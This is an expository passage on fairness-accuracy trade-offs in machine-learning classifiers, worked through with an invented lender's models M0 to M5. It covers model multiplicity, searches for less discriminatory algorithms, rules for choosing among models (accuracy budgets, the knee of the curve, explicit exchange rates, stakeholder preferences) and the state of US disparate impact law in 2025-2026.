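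Cruz and colleagues found that fairness could be improved greatly with a small loss of accuracy. Their method, Fairband, starts by training many models on about 1% of the data, scores each on a weighted average of accuracy and fairness, keeps the best third and trains those on three times as much data. It repeats this until one model remains. Their experiments covered some 40,000 models on four data sets. Compared with the same search run for accuracy alone, Fairband raised the fairness score by 93% on average and lowered the accuracy score by 7%, where accuracy meant precision or recall depending on the task. The loss of accuracy varied between data sets. On school funding requests, the fairness score rose from 35 to 87 while precision fell from 53% to 50%, but on the Adult data set precision fell by nine points.

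The strongest evidence for negligible costs comes from public programmes with room for a fixed number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, worked on four such problems:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health outreach to the 500 people most at risk of going to jail.
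- San Jose had too few inspectors to check all 4,500 of its multi-unit properties each year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in San Salvador most likely to drop out.
- A hypothetical programme would help 1,000 school projects at risk of going unfunded on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of people on the list who really were at risk. For fairness, they compared groups' recall, the share of people at risk whom the list reached. They then used earlier data to set a separate threshold for each group, to equalize recall while keeping the list the same length, and tested the thresholds on later data.

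Before the correction, recall was 50% higher for white people in Johnson County, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. Afterwards the disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. None of the precision changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84), but with few time periods to compare, a high p-value is weak evidence that nothing changed. The small size of the changes is better evidence. Precision probably held steady because many people just below the cut-off are nearly as much at risk as those just above it, so swapping some of them has little effect. The lender's problem differs in that it approves most applicants and its gap counts everyone, including people who would default.

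More recent tests give the idea partial support. Rahman and colleagues link the slight gain in accuracy they saw at low λ to the "fairness for free" effect. Two of the three also worked on the 2021 study, so their result is not independent confirmation. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports tests on four benchmark data sets, including COMPAS, Adult and German Credit. Improving accuracy lowered the total of several kinds of unfairness, while existing fairness methods mostly shifted unfairness from one measure to another. A user who narrows the selection-rate gap without losing accuracy should therefore check whether another measure, such as the equal opportunity difference, has worsened.

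### Many models with the same accuracy

Fairness can improve without a loss of accuracy largely because of model multiplicity, which means that many models with about the same accuracy treat individuals or groups differently. Suppose further training gave the lender a model that differed from M0 only in approving 80 more people in group B, of whom 40 would repay and 40 would default. The new model would still make 1,600 wrong decisions, but its gap would be 14 points instead of 18. It would also dominate M1, which makes 1,610 wrong decisions and has a gap of 15 points.

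Repeating the same training procedure can alone produce such differences, because chance affects which cases a model trains on and in what order. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained three common types of model thousands of times on data about income, employment and mortgages. The selection-rate gap often varied by about 20% between the most and least disparate versions, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. In most cases the least disparate version was almost as accurate as the most accurate one. The main exception was a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on the mortgage data, where choosing the least disparate version could lower accuracy by about 5%.

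Each of these models was trained on a sample of at most 3,000 cases. Large lenders have hundreds of thousands or millions of cases, and Hays and colleagues expect retrained models to differ less when trained on that much data.

### What limits the search

Multiplicity suggests that a firm whose model produces disparate outcomes should look for a less discriminatory one, and US law may in some circumstances expect it to. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes statistical, mathematical, computational and welfare limits on what such a search can achieve, and argues that none of them excuses a firm from looking.

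The statistical limit arises because a claimant can use data that the lender did not have when it chose its model. After the model has been in use for a year, a claimant can test alternatives on the people who applied and will almost always find one with a smaller gap. But if both sides could use only the data the lender had at the time, a claimant could propose a model that memorised those records and would fail on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues suggest asking whether the lender's search was reasonable. A lender that trained several versions of a model, for instance, should have picked the one with the best trade-off on the data it had. A claimant could still object that those data came from a different population, or that a more complex type of model would have done better.

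The mathematical limit concerns how small a disparity can be at a given level of accuracy. Laufer and colleagues illustrate it with 50 people:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 15 | 20 |
| Group 2 | 5 | 10 |

A perfect classifier approves 15 of the 35 people in group 1 (42.9%) and 5 of the 15 in group 2 (33.3%), a gap of 9.5 points. A lender can close the gap by approving defaulters in group 2 or by refusing repayers in group 1. The first takes 1.43 extra approvals and the second 3.33 refusals, so approving adds fewer errors here. The counts are fractional because a random draw settles one case.

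Their general formula measures a classifier's value to the firm as U = TPR − w·FPR. TPR is the share of repayers it approves, FPR is the share of defaulters it approves, and w is the weight the firm puts on the second. (They write λ for w, but it is not a penalty weight.) A classifier with no gap and at least the same value exists whenever the original's value is no higher than

U\* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, w·n₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

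Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of repayers and defaulters, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' repayment rates. With w = 1, the smaller of 35/20 and 15/30 is 0.5, so U\* is 1 − 0.5 × 0.095, or about 0.952. U\* falls short of 1 by 0.048, which is the 1.43 extra approvals divided by the 30 defaulters.

The most accurate classifier with no gap in approval rates is right about 97% of the time. If no decisions can be made at random, the best is 96%, which is reached by refusing one repayer in group 1 and approving one defaulter in group 2, so that both groups have an approval rate of 40%. A firm whose model is right 84% of the time could not use this bound to show that its disparity was unavoidable. But the bound doesn't help a claimant much either. It shows that a fairer model is arithmetically possible, but not that anyone could train one, because the classifier that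 reaches the bound has to know who will default.

Even if the firm knew every applicant's true chance of repaying, deciding whether a less disparate classifier of equal value exists would still be NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But Laufer and colleagues give a fast method for finding a close approximation under the same assumption. They think a firm that misses a better model is more likely to have lacked information than computing power.

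An alternative model can serve the firm and narrow the gap while making borrowers worse off. Suppose a new model raises the share of repayers it approves from 60% to 70% and the share of defaulters from 10% to 18%. A lender with w = 1 gains, since U rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If borrowers lose twice as much from a default as they gain from a good loan, their w is 2 and their U falls from 0.40 to 0.34. The people harmed can include members of the disadvantaged group. A firm can check for this harm during its search even if it is unsure how much defaults hurt its customers. U is linear in w, so a model that is better at both ends of a range of weights is better at every weight in between, and the firm needs to test only those two values.

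Laufer and colleagues also tried a very simple search. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the training data, or with new random seeds, and kept the version with the smallest gap on a validation set. They then compared it on new data with the average of all the versions. These are the results on Adult:

| Model | Change in gap | Change in U | How often the chosen version really had the smallest gap |
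|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

The gap shrank in every case. With the random forest, the firm's value also rose, but the gap shrank by a point or less. The largest reduction came with a small loss of value that was not statistically significant. On the much smaller German Credit data set, the search gave no reliable benefit. The version it chose had the smallest gap on new data between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, about as often as a random pick from 100. The method has a practical appeal for lenders because it uses group membership only to compare finished models.

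### When a search can stop

Critics object that such searches could go on indefinitely, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues quote a financial services blog that complained in 2022 that nobody had proposed limits on the effort, and they respond with a stopping rule. The firm decides in advance what it costs to train one more model and how much it values each point of reduction in disparity. Dividing the cost by the value per point gives the smallest expected improvement that would justify training another model. If a model costs $500 and the lender values a one-point reduction at $1,000, the threshold is half a point.

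After each new model, the firm calculates an upper limit on the improvement it can expect from the next one:

expected improvement ≤ u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

Here u is the smallest gap so far, t is the number of models trained (at least two), and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. The expression in brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the current best. That chance falls as the search goes on, because the next model has more earlier models to beat. Multiplying by u assumes the most favourable outcome, in which any model that beats the current best has no gap at all. The firm stops searching when the result drops below its threshold.

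If the lender's best gap remains at 12 points and δ is 5%, the limit is 5.3 points after 10 models, 0.9 after 100 and 0.12 after 1,000. With a threshold of half a point, the lender can stop after about 200 models. The limit is valid at every step, so the lender can check it repeatedly without weakening the guarantee. The lender can also tighten the limit by making stronger assumptions. For example, assuming that better models are at least as rare as worse ones halves the limit.

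The rule is cautious, and in Hays and colleagues' experiments it typically allowed tens more models than necessary. The true expected gain had fallen to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than 10. The extra training hardly mattered there, because they estimated the computing cost at $0.00004 per model, but it would matter to a firm whose models take days to train.

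The guarantee also requires every model to come from one training procedure, fixed in advance, and to meet the firm's business needs, for instance by reaching a minimum accuracy. With limited test data, it further assumes that chance inflates the measured results of the models that look best at least as much late in the search as early on. A court can therefore use the rule to establish that a firm retrained its chosen kind of model often enough, but not to decide whether the firm should have used different data, different inputs or another kind of model, or what cost the law expects it to bear.

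### Estimating the curve from outside

A claimant who wants to show that a better model exists usually lacks the firm's data and computing power, and the firm may refuse to share its model on the grounds that it is a trade secret. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes using small models to estimate the trade-off curve of the firm's larger one. The claimant would need test data, a small sample of the training data, the size of the firm's model and the amount of data used to train it.

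The claimant trains a set of small models with different penalty weights, plots each one's loss against its selection-rate gap and traces the lower edge of the points. The loss here is cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily. The claimant then fits a formula of the form

loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + s(gap)

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training cases and s is a curve whose shape depends on three more constants. Size enters only through the first three terms, so a larger model or more data moves the whole curve down without changing its shape. Putting in the firm's N and D gives an estimate of the curve for the large model. If the disputed model lies well above it, a less disparate model with the same loss probably exists.

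Cen and colleagues say that seven small models could be enough, since the formula has seven constants, but they recommend more. With only seven, no points would be left to check the fit. They also call the method conservative, because the small models the claimant finds are never quite the best possible and the formula gives an upper limit on the loss. That reasoning assumes that the formula has the right constants. In their own tests, several sets of constants fitted the same points well, and they suggest that a claimant might choose a curve below all the points, which would make the disputed model look worse.

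Cen and colleagues have so far tested their predicted curves on artificial data, using 10,000 cases with 20 features generated by a process close to the one their theory assumes. As the models grew, the predicted curves followed the measured ones well, though not perfectly. The experiments did not vary the amount of data. They do not know whether a court would accept such an estimate as proof, but they suggest it could at least support a claimant's request to see the firm's model and data.

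## Rules for choosing one model from the curve

Even a well-mapped trade-off curve does not determine which model to choose. Researchers have proposed seemingly mechanical rules for choosing one, but the rules contain judgements about how much a narrower gap is worth. Because these judgements differ, the rules below can select any model from M1 to M5 for the invented lender, depending on which rule it uses and how it sets the rule up.

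### Accuracy budgets

With an accuracy budget, the user decides how much accuracy to give up and then chooses the model with the least disparity within that limit. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) used one in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* to compare their training method with nine others. For each method, they reported the smallest disparity among models that kept at least 95% of an ordinary model's accuracy. For the lender, the same budget sets a minimum accuracy of 79.8% (95% of 84.0%). M4 meets this minimum and M5 falls just short, so the rule selects M4.

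Jung and colleagues wanted a single number for ranking methods, and they don't suggest 95% as a standard for deployed models. Anyone who borrows the figure needs to check what it is a percentage of.

| Budget | Limit for the lender | Model selected |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 95% of baseline accuracy | 79.8% accuracy | M4 |
| Lose at most 5 percentage points | 79.0% accuracy | M5 |
| Make at most 5% more wrong decisions | 1,680 wrong decisions | M2 |

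Rahman and colleagues used the second version in their case studies. Setting γ = 0.05 in Zafar and colleagues' method gives the third version if the loss is the number of wrong decisions. M2 and M5 differ by 200 approvals and 410 wrong decisions, yet a policy that specified only "a 5% accuracy budget" would permit either model.

Rules that keep a percentage of accuracy also use zero as the baseline, although a useless model can score far above zero. On Kamishima and colleagues' census records, the ordinary model was 85.1% accurate, only about nine points better than labelling everyone a low earner. Keeping 95% of that accuracy would allow a loss of 4.3 points, nearly half of the improvement. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over every combination of group and outcome. With two possible outcomes, a model that gives everyone the same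 answer scores only 50% on this measure.

A budget sets an odd trade-off, because it allows any loss of accuracy up to the limit for even a tiny reduction in disparity, but no loss beyond the limit, however large the reduction. If M4's gap were 8.9 points instead of 6, the rule would still select M4 over M3, adding 110 wrong decisions to narrow the gap by a tenth of a point.

### The knee of the curve

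Many trade-off curves start nearly flat and then drop steeply, and the bend between the two parts is called the knee. A common way to find it is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and take the model farthest from that line. For the lender, the line runs from M0 (a gap of 18 points and 84.0% accuracy) to M5 (2 points and 79.5%). M1 lies 0.74 accuracy points above it, M2 1.29, M3 1.53 and M4 1.28, so the knee is M3.

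If the lender had not trained M5, the line would have run from M0 to M4. M2 would then have been the farthest from the line, at 0.65 points above it, compared with 0.58 for M3. The lender's choice between M2 and M3 therefore depends on whether it trained M5, a much less accurate model that it might never have considered using.

The reason is that the knee rule applies a penalty to the gap that nobody chose. Along the line from M0 to M5, accuracy falls by 4.5 points as the gap narrows by 16 points, or 0.28 accuracy points per point of gap. The model highest above the line has the best accuracy after subtracting 0.28 for every point of gap. Without M5, the penalty is 0.175. In the lender's units, these penalty weights are about 28 and 17.5 wrong decisions per point of gap.

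Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, suggest choosing the knee of the curve for a related problem. They divide an attribute such as income into ranges that each contain the groups in about the same proportions, and a tolerance ε sets how much those proportions may deviate. The curve shows how far the ranges depart from equal size at each ε. On German Credit, the departure was large at ε = 0.01 and then fell suddenly, which put the knee at about 0.03.

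Their automatic search repeatedly halves the interval of possible tolerances and keeps the half in which the cost changes more, instead of using the straight line. The lender could start with tolerances from 2 to 18 points and count lost accuracy as the cost. Tightening from 18 to 10 lowers accuracy by 1.0 point and tightening from 10 to 2 lowers it by 3.5, so the search keeps the lower half. It continues in this way and ends at a tolerance of 6, which selects M4.

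So the two ways of finding "the knee" give different answers. The search is also risky on smooth curves. If each further one-point cut in the gap requires a larger sacrifice than the last, and there is a model for every tolerance, the lower half always contains the larger change, so the search continues to the strictest tolerance. It stopped at M4 only because the lender has no model between M4 and M5.

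### An explicit exchange rate

A user can instead state the maximum number of accuracy points they would give up to close the gap by one point. They then keep moving along the curve while the next step loses less accuracy per point of gap closed than that maximum. For the lender's successive steps, the loss per point is 0.03, 0.10, 0.20, 0.37 and 0.60. A maximum of 0.25 selects M3, and so does any other value between 0.20 and 0.37.

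The calculation can also be reversed to infer a lender's trade-off rate from the model it chooses. A lender that chooses M3 has accepted a rate of at least 0.20 and rejected a rate of 0.37, whether or not anyone in the firm has thought about it. A lender that keeps M0 has decided that closing the gap by one point does not justify about three more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants.

The trade-off is easier to discuss in numbers of people. Reducing the gap by one point means 20 more approvals in group B, and losing 0.20 accuracy points means 20 more wrong decisions. Whoever chooses M3 therefore accepts one more wrong decision for each additional approval in group B, but would not accept 1.8.

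### Where a price could come from

One source is the cost to the lender of each default and each refusal of a good borrower. The lender's table has enough information to separate these two kinds of mistake. Group A's approvals stay at 4,800, so the extra approvals at each step equal the extra defaults plus the extra repaid loans. The extra wrong decisions equal the extra defaults minus the extra repaid loans. The costs below assume that the lender loses $5,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a repaid loan.

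| Step | Accuracy points per point of gap | Extra defaults | Extra repaid loans | Cost to lender | Cost per point of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 to M1 | 0.03 | 35 | 25 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| M1 to M2 | 0.10 | 45 | 15 | $210,000 | $70,000 |
| M2 to M3 | 0.20 | 60 | 0 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| M3 to M4 | 0.37 | 85 | −25 | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| M4 to M5 | 0.60 | 160 | −80 | $880,000 | $220,000 |

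Measured by accuracy, closing the gap by a point costs six times as much in the third step as in the first. In money it costs only twice as much. The first step looks almost free in terms of accuracy, but the lender would lose $150,000 by taking it. (A lender with these costs should also have built M0 to approve fewer people, since it needs five good loans to cover one default.)

These figures show the cost of narrowing the gap, but someone still has to decide how much to spend. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) suggests that where a model's decisions are punitive, an organisation could set the amount it would spend to spare one more person in the disadvantaged group from a false accusation. The lender could similarly set an amount per additional approval in group B. The five steps cost $2,500, $3,500, $5,000, $7,500 and $11,000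 per additional approval, so a lender willing to spend up to $6,000 would choose M3.

A social welfare function would also count borrowers' gains and losses. Suppose a repaid loan is worth $8,000 to the borrower, a default costs the borrower $1,000, and the decisions on group A stay the same up to M3. Group B's borrowers then gain $165,000 from the step to M1, slightly more than the lender loses. They gain $75,000 from the step to M2, which costs the lender $210,000. That step is worthwhile only if the function weights a dollar to those borrowers at least 2.8 times as heavily as a dollar to the lender.

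No such weight justifies the step to M3, because both the borrowers and the lender lose money. The step adds a net 60 loans and 60 defaults, which cost the borrowers $60,000 and the lender $300,000. Anyone who still prefers M3 must have reasons other than the loans' total gains and losses.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a bank example that plots fairness against the bank's expected gain and also shows the gains for women and men. The worse-off group does better at every step towards fairness. The text suggests that stakeholders may accept three of the models, which are fair, good for both sexes and still profitable, but adds that the framework has "no principled solution" for the trade-off value itself. For the invented lender, by contrast, group B's borrowers do better under M2 than under M3, so a rule that favoured the worse-off group would stop earlier than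 one based only on the gap.

### Letting the data choose

Some researchers have tried to remove the need for the user to choose λ. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, start from the routes that can connect a characteristic such as sex to a prediction. In their example, a government predicts salaries for new employees from census data. Sex may affect the predicted salary directly, or indirectly through education or type of work. The two may instead be associated only because of background factors such as age and race. The user decides which routes are unfair. Training then adds λ times the squared violations to the error, where a violation is any remaining effect along an unfair route or any change to the effect along a permitted one.

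To find λ, the procedure splits the data into training and evaluation sets and repeatedly halves a range of possible values. At each midpoint, it trains a model and uses the evaluation data to test for statistically detectable violations. The search moves to larger values if the tests detect a violation and to smaller values otherwise. It ends close to the smallest λ at which the tests detect no violation.

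Accuracy has no say in when this search stops. The amount of evaluation data does, because small samples hide large disparities. The lender could apply the same test to its selection-rate gap, looking for the most accurate model whose gap is within the 95% margin of error. If the measured gaps and the proportions of the two groups stayed the same, the result would depend on the number of test applicants as follows:

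| Test applicants | Margin of error | Model selected |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4 points | M5 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | M4 |
| 500 | 10.9 points | M3 |
| 250 | 15.4 points | M1 |

Plečko and Bareinboim's method would allow a larger gap for a lender with less data. They expect the method to improve as the data grow, and it should if the goal is to remove an unfair effect entirely. It is less suitable for a user who would tolerate a small disparity, because with enough data the test will detect even a trivial one.

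They also calculate how much disparity removing each route eliminates per unit of extra error, which is the inverse of the exchange rate. In the salary example, removing the direct effect of sex gave the best ratio, and their hypothetical government team adopted the model that removed only that effect. The ratio helps the team decide which effect to remove first, but not whether to remove the indirect effect as well, whose removal caused the largest increase in error.

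Cruz and colleagues' Fairband search has an automatic setting for a different purpose, which is to spare users from needing specialist knowledge to pick a weight. It scores each model as α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness, with

α = 0.5 + 0.5 × (mean fairness − mean performance)

where the means cover the models trained so far. If those models are accurate but unfair, α falls and fairness counts for more. For the final selection, the means cover every model in the search.

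The lender's six models have a mean accuracy of 0.83 and a mean adverse impact ratio of 0.83, so α is almost exactly one half and the rule selects M5. Equal weights are not neutral here, because reducing the gap by one point raises the ratio by 1.7 points. The weights therefore make a one-point reduction in the gap worth about 1.7 points of accuracy. That is nearly three times the accuracy lost per point of gap in the last step, where the loss is greatest.

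The setting did better in Cruz and colleagues' own case, a set of more than 500,000 applications for bank accounts. The models had to catch fraudsters while wrongly refusing no more than 5% of honest applicants. Fairness was the lowest rate of wrongful refusal in any age group divided by the highest. These are the average test results from 15 runs:

| Search | Frauds caught | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|
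| Performance only | 68.4% | 0.35 |
| Automatic α | 64.0% | 0.74 |
| α fixed at 0.5 | 52.6% | 0.81 |

Compared with the performance-only search, the automatic setting approved 411 more honest older applicants a month. About one application in 100 was fraudulent, so the 4.4-point drop in frauds caught means roughly 37 more missed frauds a month. Many banks might accept that exchange. But both searches had the same 5% cap, so some of the gain for older applicants probably came from refusing more honest younger ones.

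### Asking people

If every rule implies a weighting of performance against fairness, one alternative is to ask people for their own weights. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, argue that people should set these weights only after seeing the available trade-offs. Their method first trains many models and maps performance against four fairness measures. People then discuss the conflicts and choose weights, which are used to select a model.

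In an example about law school admissions, a university and its diversity committee begin by giving performance and equal acceptance rates a weight of 0.5 each. They then compare two models with similar error rates. One accepts 13% of Black applicants and leaves a gap of 18 points in acceptance rates. The other accepts 8% and leaves a gap of 23 points, but it treats similarly qualified applicants more alike.

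The university and the committee worry that the first model would admit more students who later struggle, and that those students' results would increase prejudice against later applicants. They change the weights to 0.5 on performance, 0.2 on equal acceptance rates and 0.3 on similar treatment. Both parties are imaginary, so the case shows how such a discussion could go but is not evidence that real committees would change their minds.

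People who negotiate weights can also misjudge their effect, because equal weights can lead to unequal concessions. In Rahman and colleagues' second case study, on predicting heavy use of medical care, two imagined parties prefer different fairness ratios. Healthcare providers could reach 0.91 on their preferred ratio if they chose alone, and public health officials could reach 0.96 on theirs. With equal weights, the providers got 0.81 and the officials 0.93, so the providers gave up more than three times as much. Each party gave up 0.04 when the providers' ratio had 90% of the weight.

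Metric elicitation infers a performance formula from people's choices between classifiers, without asking them for weights. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) proposes showing people two classifiers at a time and asking which they prefer. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends the idea to disparities between groups. People need to see only the classifiers' rates of correct and incorrect decisions, because the comparison depends only on those rates.

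The lender could ask a manager to choose between M2 and M3. If the manager prefers M3, the trade-off parameter is at least 0.20. If the manager also prefers M3 to M4, it is at most 0.37. Those two answers are enough to select M3 from the six models, and asking about a hypothetical pair of models could narrow the range further.

The 2018 paper's procedures need few questions and tolerate some wrong answers, but they assume that the person's preferences follow a formula of a known type, such as a weighted sum. A weighted sum cannot describe someone who cares a lot about getting the gap below 10 points but little about reducing it further. The 2020 paper also suggests running two classifiers on an internet service and inferring the public's preference from how much people use each version. This may work for film recommendations, but usage is poor evidence of whether people think a service is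 fair.

Surveys reach more people but usually collect less information from each. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States, asking each about automated decisions in one of four scenarios (mortgages, hiring, health insurance or prison sentences). The question on fairness and accuracy offered four systems, ranging from one that strongly favoured one group but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect. Preferences depended heavily on the scenario, and participants were sometimes willing to accept bias to get an outcome they wanted.

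Answers to this question would be a poor guide for the lender. The favoured group was brunettes, and people may object much more to bias against groups that have historically faced discrimination. Words such as "slightly" and "highly" can't be converted into a numerical trade-off. Participants also tended to see an unfair result as an inaccurate one, so they may not have thought they were trading accuracy for fairness.

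In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) collected numerical limits instead. In individual sessions, 26 people with no expertise in AI assessed a credit-rating model and chose which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each one and how much unfairness to allow. Their limits varied, but they were stricter than the ones experts commonly use, which Luo and colleagues give as a ratio of at least 80% or a difference of at most 10%. For the lender, those two limits select M2 and M3, so a stricter one could lead to M4 or M5. But the tasks didn't ask participants how much accuracy they would give up, so they may have set stricter limits than they would have if they had considered the loss of accuracy.

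### Whose preferences, and how stable

Luo and colleagues argue that the people a model judges should take part as equals with experts. Bosri and colleagues make a similar case for the public because it is the largest group that automated decisions affect. Both arguments are reasonable, but the people affected by a lender's model want different things. They include good borrowers whom M0 refuses, people who would default on a loan under M3, and customers who may pay higher interest to cover the losses.

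Once a lender has decided whom to ask, it needs a rule for combining the answers. Suppose shareholders would give up 0.05 accuracy points for each one-point reduction in the gap, past applicants 0.15 and a civil rights group 0.70. The average is 0.30, which selects M3, while the median is 0.15, which selects M2. Averaging also lets a group move the result toward its preference by exaggerating. If the civil rights group claimed it would give up 5 points, the average would rise to about 1.7 and select M5, but the median would stay the same.

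There is little evidence on whether people would give the same answer twice. Bosri and colleagues surveyed their participants once, and Luo and colleagues held one session with each of theirs. Answers could easily depend on how the question is worded and what information comes with it. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment on the effect of information. Participants learn, for example, that a model trained only on one racial group is 88% accurate and a model trained only on another is 78% accurate, and the researchers examine how such information affects judgements of fairness. If it changes those judgements, whoever writes the briefing has some control over the trade-off people choose.

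A change in weights can reflect learning about the consequences rather than unreliable preferences, as it did for the imagined university and committee in Robertson and colleagues' example. A lender could check whether wording alone changes people's answers by asking the same people about the same step in two ways: once as losing 0.6 points of accuracy to reduce the gap by 3 points, and once as making 60 more wrong decisions to approve 60 more applicants in group B. The answers don't have to match exactly. If one implies giving up at most 0.22 points of accuracy per point of gap and the other 0.35, both select M3, but answers of 0.15 and 0.45 would leave the lender choosing between M2 and M4.

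## Whether US law requires or forbids adjusting a model for disparity

US law can penalise a lender for ignoring a gap in outcomes between groups (disparate impact) or for narrowing it in the wrong way (disparate treatment). Since April 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, and they now argue that it pushes firms into disparate treatment.

### Statutes and agency policy

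A president can tell agencies to stop bringing disparate impact cases, and an agency can rewrite its own regulations, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means and no longer defer to an agency's reading. A firm's duty therefore depends mainly on which statute covers its decisions.

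| Decision | Statute | Basis for disparate impact claims | Federal agencies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and promotion | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Text of the statute since 1991 | DOJ reads it narrowly |
| Mortgages and rented housing | Fair Housing Act | Supreme Court ruling of 2015 | The housing department has proposed removing its regulations |
| Credit cards, car loans, personal loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed | The main enforcement agencies say there is none |

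The federal retreat began with Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, which told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of all statutes to the extent that they include disparate impact liability. By the end of August 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, had deleted disparate impact from its examination manual. According to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025), the agency's examiners now look only for disparate treatment.

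The rule is firmest in hiring. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII barred a power company from requiring a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with job performance. Congress wrote this doctrine into Title VII in 1991. If a rejected applicant sued an employer whose hiring model resembled M0, the employer would still have to justify the model, regardless of the government's policy.

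In the view of the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel, an employer need show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related. Almost any model with some power to predict performance would meet that standard. The Office also says claimants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than other practices or outside factors.

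The 1991 Act is the weak point in this reading, because its stated purposes include restoring the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and later rulings, as it stood before the Court relaxed it in 1989. DOJ reads the Act as reversing only the 1989 ruling on who carries the burden of persuasion. In any case, National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private parties or under state law.

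The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, is also withdrawing its guidance. In October 2026 it sent the White House a plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths benchmark. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* calls the rescission a proposal, while *The Big Ten*, the law firm Constangy's summary of the EEOC's agenda, lists it as a final rule. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed references to the Guidelines from the regulations on federal hiring. Rescission would leave employers without an official benchmark, but their duty under Title VII would remain.

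The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. The Court also held that a statistical gap is not enough. The claimant must identify a policy that causes the gap, and the defendant must have room to explain what valid interest the policy serves. In January, HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed removing its regulations on these claims, and it still described the removal as a proposal in a notice saved in late August. Removing the regulations would not overturn the Court's ruling.

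### The dispute over credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all lending, including the credit cards, car loans and personal loans that the Fair Housing Act mostly leaves out. For decades its main regulation, Regulation B, said that Congress meant an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the test and stated that ECOA does not provide for it. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

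The bureau's argument is based on the wording of the statutes. Title VII forbids practices that "adversely affect" workers because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making housing "unavailable" because of race. The Supreme Court has treated phrases like these as evidence that Congress cared about effects. ECOA says only that creditors may not discriminate. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* quotes the bureau's conclusion that ECOA lacks the "effects-based language" of the other statutes. The bureau added that the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied solely on the legislative history of ECOA's 1976 amendments.

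Opponents answer that Congress, regulators and courts have agreed on the broader reading for fifty years. The National Fair Housing Alliance made that argument in a suit filed on 27 May in Washington, DC (NFHA, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor lists its fellow plaintiffs as the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, which help lenders find and reduce bias in their models. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

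The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces ECOA against some lenders, adopted the CFPB's view in August 2026. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* cites a second DOJ opinion that reaches the same conclusion. The FTC acknowledges that some courts have endorsed such claims but objects that none of them addressed the textual argument. A year earlier, it had dropped the discrimination count from a case against a car dealer because it had no evidence of disparate treatment. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, has changed his position since August 2024. In *Commissioner Ferguson Concurring Statement*, he accepted a disparate impact count against another dealer "with some reservation" because the agency and the courts had applied the theory before.

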